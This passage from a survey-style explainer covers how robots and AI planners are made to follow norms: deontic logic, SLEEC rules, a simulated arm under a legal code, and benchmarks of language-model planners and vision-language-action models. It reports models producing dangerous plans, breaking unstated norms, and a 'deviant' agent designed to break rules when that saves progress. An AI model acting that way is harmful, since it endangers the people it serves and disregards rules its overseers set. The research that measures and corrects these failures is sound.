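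In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. There is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on when the robot arrives one step later, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Together these are less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. This result depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the penalties would be 3.98 for interrupting and 200 for the dirty floor, so vacuuming would be the better choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable.

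They assume that the robot knows the probability of every result of every action, and that somebody has supplied the formulas and weights. The method therefore depends on a world model, since the robot could not have ranked its options without knowing the one-in-eight chance. It doesn't compare outcomes with a baseline, so the norm against injury counts every injury, including those the robot had no part in. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

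If the household translated "do not cause damage" as G vase_intact ("the vase is always intact"), the robot would violate the rule even if a draught blew the vase over and broke it. A formula that kept the word "cause" would need a statement such as "the robot broke the vase". Temporal logic allows that statement in a formula but doesn't specify when it is true, so the designer would also need a causal model.

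### Duties that begin with a violation

Many rules include instructions for what to do after somebody breaks them. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example of a fine for returning library books late. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example from legislation. If an organisation approved to assess AI systems fails in its duties, the authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

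Such duties cause trouble in simple deontic logics, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with an example of four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. In the usual translation into logic, the first two sentences imply that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Yet people understand all four without noticing any contradiction.

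Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubted that linear temporal logic suits real-life norms, because conduct that includes a violation may still comply with the law if the offender compensates for it. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that his argument rules out only one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". A designer can instead require compensation to follow any violation. For the study, the formula is G(in_study → F ¬in_study). It makes the robot leave but doesn't record that entering was wrong, so the designer has to keep the original formula as well.

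Defeasible deontic logic has a notation for both exceptions and repairs. It uses a set of facts, a set of rules and a ranking of rules that may conflict. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, applies unless a conflicting rule defeats it. The letter O marks an obligation and P a permission. The household's rule about the study could become:

- r1: robot ⇒O ¬in_study ⊗ leave_study
- r2: smoke_in_study ⇒P in_study
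- r2 outranks r1

The symbol ⊗ means that the second obligation takes over if the robot violates the first. The robot must stay out when there is no smoke, and if it is already inside, it must leave. If there is smoke, it may go in. Learning a new fact can therefore cancel an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic.

### Rules with "unless"

Engineers, lawyers and ethicists have developed a simpler format for rules with exceptions, called SLEEC rules (for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"). In the standard example, a nursing home robot should open the curtains when a resident asks. If she is undressed, it should refuse and explain why, but if she is also highly distressed, it should open them.

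Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into three ordinary conditionals:

- If she asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Standard software can then work out the robot's obligations from three facts the robot has to sense: whether she asked, whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed. The robot doesn't predict who might look in through the window, because the people who wrote the rule have already considered that.

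"Undressed" still has borderline cases. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) handles them by having the resident score each kind of clothing and set a threshold for being dressed. In its example, the threshold is 0.8, a top scores 0.4, trousers 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and a hat 0.1. She counts as dressed in a top and trousers, which add up to 0.9, but not in a top and a hat, which add up to 0.5. A nightgown is just enough, but it would not be if she had set the threshold at 0.85. The resident still has to decide what counts as dressed, and the calculation then applies her decision consistently.

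Software can apply the rules quickly and reliably once it has the facts. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps patients with diet and exercise. Their software selected the right obligation in all 750 test cases and added about 76 milliseconds on average. But in these tests the software received conditions such as "the user has physical issues" directly, so the robot never had to recognise them.

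Rules can also conflict with each other before any robot uses them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless she does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If she refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot has to call within two minutes but may not call for another three. Software that checks pairs of rules can find this conflict.

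A second tool found a worse problem. The rule would stop the robot from calling help for an unconscious person, because she cannot agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues corrected the rule by applying the ban only to people who respond, but the robot then needs a way to tell whether someone is responding.

### When the household changes its mind

People rarely list all their exceptions in advance. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) built a conversational agent that updates a person's norms as she states new ones. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether it can prove that she would permit it. Their main example is Karli, who keeps changing her instructions about her medical records.

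| Karli's statements | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|
| She bans sharing her records, then allows telling her husband her prescriptions | It may tell him her prescriptions but nothing else |
| She requires sharing her health conditions with her children, then bans sharing her records | It may no longer tell the children |
| She allows sharing her records and bans telling her husband her prescriptions, in either order | It may share her records, but not her prescriptions with him |
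| She allows sharing her records and bans upsetting her husband, in either order | It may share them only if this will not upset him |

The designer also has to choose a default for when Karli has said nothing. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permitting simple ones, such as walking.

The agent answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between two norms. In one, Plato tells it not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. Neither statement is narrower than the other, since one is about a person and the other about a drink. Under the researchers' rule for resolving conflicts, the ban therefore takes priority, and the agent refuses to tell Socrates that Plato likes juice. A real speaker, however, might have meant juice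 to be an exception.

The tests covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and the agent can follow only one person's norms at a time. It also needs background knowledge to work out which statements overlap. It can look up that juice is a drink, but in the last row of the table it would have to predict how Karli's husband will react, and the logic does not provide that prediction.

### A legal code for a simulated arm

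Waldner and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic to limit a robot that plans with a learned world model. In their experiment, a simulated arm has to push a cube from one of the eight outer cells of a three-by-three grid to the opposite one. The direct route goes through the centre cell, which is forbidden. Each cell is 13.3 centimetres wide, and the cube is 9 centimetres wide. Each agent made 400 runs, attempting each of the eight tasks 50 times with small variations.

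A coloured sign changes what the law requires. It turns yellow at the start, and the robot must take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has not been in the centre, the sign then turns green, and a permission to cross the centre outranks the ban. If the cube has been there, the sign turns red. The law then requires the cube to be in the centre while the ban still forbids it, and another rule resolves this conflict by requiring the robot to stop moving. If the cube is in the centre without permission, a repair duty requires the robot to push it to the nearest legal cell.

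Small networks called probes read the cube's position from the world model's latent states, and the position determines whether statements such as "the cube is in cell 4" are true. The planner chooses a sequence of up to three pushes, carries out the first push and then plans again. The law can therefore rule out a push before the arm makes it.

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that respond differently to a predicted violation. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards every push it predicts will be illegal. The "deviant" agent subtracts half a cell's width of progress for each violation, so it breaks the law if the shortcut saves more than that.

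The social agent complied in 64.7% of runs, almost six times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent, because breaking the law turned the sign red and stopped the social agent. It complied in 93% of runs when it used the same rules and planner but had the simulator's true positions instead of the world model's estimates. Most of its violations therefore came from errors in perception and prediction rather than the legal reasoning. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push.

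The social agent also responded to changes in the law. When the sign forbade the centre, the agent moved the cube there at 7.4% of opportunities, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green. In a separate test, the researchers added a rule partway through each run requiring the cube to be returned to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment, usually under a permission that the new rule had just cancelled. The robot moved it out by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs.

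### The gap between the world and the words

Waldner and colleagues call the first source of failure the grounding isomorphism gap. Grounding means connecting a word in a rule to what the robot's sensors and models register. The gap occurs when errors in this step give the legal reasoner false facts. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. A cube in the middle of a neighbouring cell is 2.15 centimetres from the forbidden one, so an average error towards that cell is enough to put the cube's edge over the line. For one push in a hundred, the prediction was off by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

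These errors also made the robot correct violations that had not happened. The social agent's repair duty took effect 129 times, but in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. A home robot with the same fault might mistake the hallway for the study, drop a box there and hurry away. The compliance rate does not include the effects of these false alarms.

Adding a safety margin, by having the planner treat the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was, raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the agent also reached its goal more often. This recovered 24 of the 28.3 percentage points between this agent and the one with perfect perception. However, a margin of 19 centimetres, enough to cover all but the worst 1% of errors, would leave the cube with no legal place to go on a grid this small. A better world model would reduce the need for such margins.

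A robot can also account for its own uncertainty. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), a robot has a rule against throwing away things that people own. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it is 75% sure that the rule applies, and it keeps the wallet if that figure is above a threshold the user sets. The arm could use a similar threshold for its repair duty. With a high threshold, the arm would avoid many of the false repairs but would also miss some real violations.

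### The gap between the verdict and the motion

Waldner and colleagues call the second problem the ontological isomorphism gap. After the logic yields the conclusion that the cube must stay out of the centre cell, an engineer still has to decide whether this applies to the cube's centre point or its whole footprint, and to its whole path or only where it comes to rest after a push. They rescored the same runs under all four combinations of these choices.

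| What must stay out of the centre cell | Realistic | Deviant | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole footprint, along the whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Whole footprint, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Centre point, along the whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Centre point, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The social agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on how the rule is read, even though the cube's motion is the same. This 32.3-point difference is larger than the improvement from perfect perception. The two gaps also affect each other. The centre point of a cube in the middle of a neighbouring cell is 6.65 centimetres from the line, so most prediction errors that break the rule on the footprint reading do not break it on the centre-point reading.

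The researchers did not rerun the experiment under each reading. An arm that planned using the centre-point reading would probably push the cube closer to the forbidden cell and might then comply less often than the table suggests.

The right reading depends on what the rule is for, so a better world model would not reveal it. If the centre cell stands for a patch of wet paint, even a corner of the cube sliding across it does damage, so the strictest reading fits. If the cell stands for a parking space that must stay free, only the cube's resting place matters.

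The experiment used one cube, which could not rotate, on one small grid in a simulator. The rule was also unusually precise, because the cell had exact edges and none of the words had borderline cases. With a rule like "Do not disturb anyone", both gaps would remain, and it would also be unclear what counts as disturbing someone. Since the ban concerned only where the cube was, the robot never had to work out what would have happened if it had left the cube alone.

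Waldner and colleagues discovered how many readings were possible only when they built the grid and tried to enforce the ban, which, they note, someone drafting a law would never do. They recommend that each rule come with the interpretation its writers intended, so that others can check the engineer's choice. For the household, "stay out of the study" could come with a line saying that no part of the robot, and nothing it is carrying, may pass the door frame at any time.

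## Do language-guided robots notice and follow norms in a scene?

The household can clarify "stay out of the study" by saying which parts of the robot the rule covers, but people leave most norms unstated. Few parents would think to tell a robot not to put a knife down beside a toddler. Language models have learned many such norms from text, and vision-language models can connect text with camera images, so engineers use both to give robots these norms without programming them in.

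Many of these norms concern semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that a robot can foresee only by knowing what things are and what they are for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) gives the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot could do either without bumping into anything. Sinha and colleagues think there is no sharp line between semantic and physical safety, but semantic hazards depend more on context and their harm tends to come later.

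A language model can serve as the robot's planner. Given a request and a description or picture of the room, it lists steps, such as "open the drawer" and "put the knife in the drawer", for other software to carry out. It can also check another program's plans. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a checker called RoboGuard, in which a language model that never receives the user's messages turns general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the current scene. This automates some of the translation that engineers did by hand for the cube and the forbidden cell, but it works only if the model identifies the scene correctly and the general rules are sound.

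Some designers write the norms as a "constitution", a list of rules given to the model before it makes any decision. A vision-language-action model may have no separate step for checking such a list, in which case any knowledge of norms has to influence the robot's movements through the network itself.

### Robot constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests semantic safety with questions based on real images and hospital injury reports. The paper also introduced a way to produce constitutions from data. A model is given many undesirable situations and summarises rules that would prevent them, rather than starting from a few abstract laws like Asimov's.

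*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) applied the idea to science fiction. A language model recalled decisions that robots and AI systems faced in 824 films, television series, novels and science books, suggested better and worse alternatives, and wrote more than 13,000 rules. To assemble a constitution, the model went through these rules one at a time and rejected any that had ethical problems or overlapped with a more important rule. For a constitution of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems. It could then amend each surviving rule by generating cases in which the rule would go wrong. Some rules needed amending, such as one from the play *R.U.R.* that forbids robots to start violence except in self-defence.

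With a constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 95.8% of the time, up from 79.4% without one. When the prompt encouraged bad behaviour, a constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%. However, the test used only the 264 answers, to 51 questions, on which the human raters agreed. This excludes many of the borderline cases that make a rule ambiguous, so a robot could score well and still fail to determine whether a ban on dogs covers a guide dog.

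The model also received a written account of each situation, so it didn't have to pick out the important facts itself. A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, includes images and videos. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that leading models of September 2025 tended to score lower on images, videos and questions about actions than on text.

### Norms that nobody mentions

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners follow a norm that nobody has mentioned. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel and looking for a friend's ball. In every scene, the planner can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm, and the facts that make the norm relevant are visible. For example, a crosswalk lies between the robot and the bin it has to reach.

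The planner receives a first-person picture, a second picture with each object numbered, the goal and a list of possible actions. It has up to three rounds to plan, act and look again. One program checks whether it reached the goal, and another checks whether it followed the norm throughout, so a robot that crosses the road in the wrong place fails the second check even if it arrives safely.

Zhao and colleagues ran each scene three times with each of three planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the first run, they gave the planner only the goal. In the second, they added a broad hint, such as a request to follow traffic rules. In the third, they stated the rule itself, such as to use the crosswalk. They ran 1,650 trials for each kind of instruction.

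When given only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. They reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 trials. The table shows how often they followed the norm in some of the tasks.

| Task | Goal only | Broad hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Wash used dishes | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
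| Give way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Avoid interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| All 11 tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The task about private rooms resembles the household's rule about the study. A friend asks the robot to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. When the planners were given only the goal, they followed the norm in one of 150 trials.

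Across all the tasks, telling the planners the rule reduced failures to identify the norm from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but increased failures to combine the norm with the goal from 6.8% to 21.9%. In the task about interrupting, for example, a lost robot has to ask for directions, and one person nearby is free while others are talking. Planners given the rule interrupted less often, but in many trials they avoided interrupting by not asking anyone. The share of trials in which they both kept the norm and asked somebody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

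All three planners now have successors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better. Zhao and colleagues point out that their norms are not universal and that the simulator leaves out sensor noise and the details of movement.

### Noticing and knowing

A planner might break a norm because it never learned the norm or because it didn't connect the norm to the scene. The broad hint, "Follow traffic rules", helps separate these explanations. It doesn't mention crosswalks, so a planner that starts using the crosswalk after receiving it must already have had the rule in some form.

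Zhao and colleagues investigated this further with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, they described the relevant facts in words without stating the norm. In another, they gave the planner the five closest matches from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 social norms. They also trained a small vision-language model, NormPredictor, to suggest from the picture which facts and which norm matter.

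| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the goal | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Suggestion from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

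Describing the facts helped planners almost as much as stating the rule, while general norms hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners struggle more to identify the relevant evidence in a scene than to obtain general knowledge of norms.

Their evidence supports this, but the gap between 24.5% and 67.1% probably exaggerates it. Nobody checked whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant. If the search returned norms about behaviour in a library, the planner still lacked the one it needed. Some of the descriptions also went beyond the facts. The one for private rooms prompted the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open. The one for dishes included a prediction about what happens after the meal, namely that the food would dirty the tableware.

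A person who describes a street scene by mentioning only the crosswalk has already selected the relevant object for the robot, even if the description is purely factual. The robots in Dennett's story about the bomb on the wagon failed because they could not make that selection themselves. A fairer test would describe the crosswalk along with everything else visible in the scene, such as lamp posts and parked cars.

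NormPredictor is better evidence that a robot can learn to select the relevant norm, because it received only the picture and the goal. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. Withholding the picture from it lowered the planner's compliance from 50.2% to 36.7%, so NormPredictor's suggestions depended partly on what was visible. It helped least with private rooms, where the planner reached the goal without breaking the norm in only 16% of scenes.

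People quickly recognise many norms from a picture of a place, but researchers had asked them about norms in the experiments that showed this. Robots given the broad hint are therefore more comparable to people than robots given only the goal.

### Planning well and planning safely

More capable planners might overlook norms less often. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 language models with written tasks, so the models didn't have to perceive the scene. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can put the knife on the table, or open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it.

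Zhang and colleagues attach a condition to each dangerous action. For example, putting a knife on a table adds one to a danger counter only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and leaves the counter at zero. The model's input includes the child's location, but not the fact that this makes the action dangerous.

The main comparison used 1,044 tasks that a panel of models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but produced a dangerous plan for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but almost one in five of its working plans was dangerous, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

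To separate planning from safety, the researchers also ran each plan as though every step were possible and recorded whether it avoided danger. The share of tasks that a model completes safely, S, is then close to a product:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the plan works, and SI is the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it works. F × SI is 0.005 × 0.414, or 0.2%, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 0.525 × 0.520, or 27%, for one with 405 billion. The larger model completes far more tasks safely, mostly because more of its plans work. Its rate of avoiding danger is only about 11 percentage points higher.

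Three commercial models that reason at length before answering avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, compared with 38% to 57% for the 18 open models. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell which part of the commercial models' training caused the gap. Reasoning alone does not explain it, because the open models that reason also scored between 38% and 57%.

Tasks with normative dangers, such as invading privacy or interrupting a church service, made up 15.7% of the tasks on which every model in the panel avoided danger and 42.5% of those on which none did. These tasks needed fewer steps on average than tasks with physical dangers, so they were not harder to plan. Models also did badly when the danger was to something outside the task, such as an object next to the one the robot was moving.

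Adding irrelevant actions to the list of available ones lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of avoiding danger by 24.4 percentage points, though the model still produced working plans almost every time. This fits the findings on unstated norms, because the dangers stayed the same and only the amount of distracting information changed. A real hallway has far more distractions than these task descriptions.

The researchers ran the commercial models in November 2025. Newer models still make many mistakes on a newer test with pictures. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions on 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer sequences.

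### The same movement with a different object

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may fail to do something dangerous only because it lacks the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. If the robot hands over the toy but not the knife, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

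Four models, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0, were trained on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. In 61% of dangerous runs, it reached the point where harm was about to happen, so many of its failures came from a poor grip or bad aim rather than refusal.

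A real robot arm running π0 behaved similarly. It completed 89% of safe handovers to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, and 82% of unsafe ones. Across five kinds of task, it completed 46.0% of safe instructions and 39.6% of unsafe ones.

In one of two remedies, Chen and colleagues mixed in an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and then withdraws. On the real arm, this cut unsafe completions to 0.4% without reducing safe ones. In simulation, π0's rate of unsafe completions fell from 33% to 4%. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose instructions and pictures looked almost alike, such as those about handing things to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect the model had learned the surface features of dangerous scenes, which works for a power socket but not when the danger depends on who receives what.

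The other remedy was an external checker, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, which could stop the robot before it did harm. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of dangers to people, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. A household that relied on it to enforce "do not cause damage" would get little protection for its valuables.

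The checker also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It caught 92% of hazards from the instruction alone and 24% from the picture alone. With both, it caught 83% but raised fewer false alarms than with the instruction alone (14% instead of 25%). The wording doesn't help a robot told to "clear the hallway", because the instruction doesn't mention the vase.

These results suggest that models can associate knives and babies with danger but still fail to use that association when they move. Chen and colleagues think training on actions may suppress or bypass the knowledge in the underlying vision-language model. Sinha and colleagues describe a related mismatch, in which a robot produces a sensible plan and then acts against it.

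Newer vision-language-action models, such as π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, also break safety conditions while succeeding at their tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks violated at least one condition in 18% to 28% of runs. One condition is that no object outside the task moves more than 5 millimetres. The conditions concern force, tilt and displacement, so they don't test whether a model can tell a toy from a knife.

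### Rules that a household states

A robot can also fail by following a common norm where a family has a different one. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models in 750 episodes of simulated household life, including a set about a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year. The robot receives the family's rules in words. A model that only imitates what most people do could pass when the rules match custom, so the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes. For example, the robot had to serve children before elders.

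Seven leading models tried each episode, giving 77 model-episode pairs. The model passed under the original rule in 57 of these pairs, and in 56 of those 57 it also passed when the rule was reversed. The models were therefore using the rule they were given, not just their knowledge of Korean customs.

The robot had been told exactly which rule applied, so this success is consistent with the poor results on unstated norms. It also suggests that supplying written rules can work well when they are specific to the household and fit the situation, unlike supplying five loosely matching entries from a large collection.

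In LUDIUS, a robot can't satisfy a rule just by refusing to act. In one example, the household bans speakers after ten at night, and at ten past eleven someone asks for the news. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. GPT-6 Astra passed the most episodes overall (83.5%), followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (82.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (80.3%). Gemini 4 Argon passed 75.9%, and the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3%.

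Even the newest models missed some dangers, leaving broken glass on a counter and serving alcohol to someone whose medication restricted it. The best model from each of six developers passed, on average, 66% of episodes that required working out what another person knew or believed, compared with 87% of those that required remembering someone's preferences. A robot needs both abilities to follow the rule "do not disturb anyone".

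### Inferring constraints from the scene

If robots have trouble noticing what matters, designers can add a separate step to look for it. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system with a library of safety constraints. Before planning, a small trained model predicts which constraints apply to the task and the image. An inspector then checks the plan and can write a missing constraint, which the system adds to the library for future use.

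*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that doesn't use a library. CORE gives a vision-language model the camera image and a general guideline, such as to respect the social norms of pedestrians. The model then lists safe and unsafe regions in a fixed format. For example, it lists the area around a wet-floor sign and the space between cones in a row of traffic cones as unsafe.

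A second model finds these objects in the image, and the system projects the regions onto a map with cells 20 centimetres wide. It treats a cell as safe if at least half of the camera points in it belong to a safe region. If a cell has 12 safe points and 18 unsafe ones, the estimated safe fraction is 12 / 30 = 0.4, so the robot stays out of that cell.

The last step limits the robot's speed towards the nearest unsafe region to 0.25 × h metres per second, where h is its distance from that region in metres. The robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second when it is two metres away, but at only 0.1 when it is 40 centimetres away. It slows down as it gets closer, so it never enters the region, provided that the map is right.

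Half of the 60 simulated runs sent the robot somewhere it should not go, such as behind a line of cones, and the other half sent it somewhere harmless.

| How the robot got its constraints | Harmless runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| From the scene, with CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| From the researchers, who supplied the correct ones | 100% | 96.6% |
| From a language model that had not seen the scene | 93.3% | 16.6% |
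| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The third row resembles the result with general norms from NormBank. A language model that had to write its rules in advance produced generic ones, such as avoiding hazard signs, which covered only the obvious cases. CORE gave the right result in 86.6% of runs on a real four-legged robot in a laboratory. Most of the failures in these runs came from misplacing a boundary or misidentifying an object.

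The vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, took about four seconds per image. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers about two metres in that time. In a few simulated runs, the model missed a hazard at first and corrected itself too late. Newer versions exist, such as the Gemma 4 models that Kim and colleagues tested.

CORE turns rules about results into rules about places. The robot doesn't need to predict that someone will slip or that a forklift will swing round, because the model has already linked the sign or the forklift with an area to avoid. The robot predicts only its own movement over the next moment, as with the study door.

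Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the robot's arm stays well away from the pitcher, moving the lamp will make the cord pull the pitcher off the table. Keeping a safe distance from the pitcher is therefore the wrong constraint, and the robot has to work out what the cord will do to find the right one.

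### Could a robot pass these tests by association?

A robot can pass most of the tests so far if it has learned associations such as crossing at crosswalks, waiting in queues and putting knives in drawers when children are nearby. Such associations are on the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. They could still come from a world model inside the robot's network, but passing the tests would not show that it has one.

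The scenes in NormAct mostly concern types of action and forbidden places, so recognising the situation is enough to follow the norm. Washing the dishes might require predicting that they will be dirty after the meal, but a habit of washing up after eating would produce the same behaviour. A habit based on custom would fail on the reversed rules in LUDIUS, but a model needs only to read the rule and tell children from elders to pass.

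The written planning tasks come closer to requiring prediction, since each danger is an effect of an action in a particular state. But the danger counter depends only on the action and the state just before it, so a robot with a complete list of dangerous combinations would never fail. The counter also doesn't compare the result with a baseline, so putting a knife on the table near a child adds one even if another knife is already there.

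Chen and colleagues call their paired scenes "counterfactual" because the scenes in each pair differ in one important fact. The researchers compare the two scenes, but the robot acts in one at a time and never has to consider the other.

One question in ASIMOV-2.0 is worded as a counterfactual. Given a video of an accident, a model must identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. A model could answer by simulating an intervention at each moment, but it might also succeed by learning to pick a moment shortly before contact. The "what if" questions in Causal-Plan-Bench are also counterfactual, but answering them doesn't require inferring anything hidden.

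Tsai and colleagues propose paired tests that would be harder to pass by association. In one, the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the path of the cord changes, so the robot must predict the effect unless it has already encountered many snagged cords. In another, the robot must choose a cloth to wipe a pale chair. A dark, folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still has paint on it, so the robot must infer whether paint remains from its memory of an interrupted rinse.

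Neither test measures whether a robot considers if the damage would have happened anyway. Researchers could test this by simulating equal numbers of the two kinds of house from the shelf example, one where only wedges bring down shelves that would have stayed up and one where only new brackets do. The robot could inspect the wall before choosing a method. If it had only learned to associate wedges with safety, it would choose the more harmful method in half of the houses. The researchers would also need to vary why shelves fall, because otherwise a robot could learn to link crumbling plaster with wedges and pass without comparing outcomes.

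## What do driverless cars show about ambiguous rules on the road?

Most household robots that follow rules are still in laboratories, but driverless cars already have to follow traffic law on public roads. When they break it, regulators can require the manufacturer to explain why, so outsiders can sometimes learn whether a car failed to detect something, made a wrong prediction, misinterpreted the rule or planned badly.

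### How far is a safe distance?

Drivers must keep far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop if it brakes. A driver who follows too closely breaks this rule even if the car in front never brakes. Similarly, a robot that swings a knife through a crowded kitchen endangers the cooks even if it doesn't touch them.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical version of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The safe distance is

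d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its guaranteed braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

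Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. At most, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before braking. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

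The rule can also be read more strictly, to mean that a driver must be able to stop even if the car in front stops instantly, for example because it hits a wall.

| What the front car does | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 40 m | 22 m |
| Stops dead | 65 m | 47 m |

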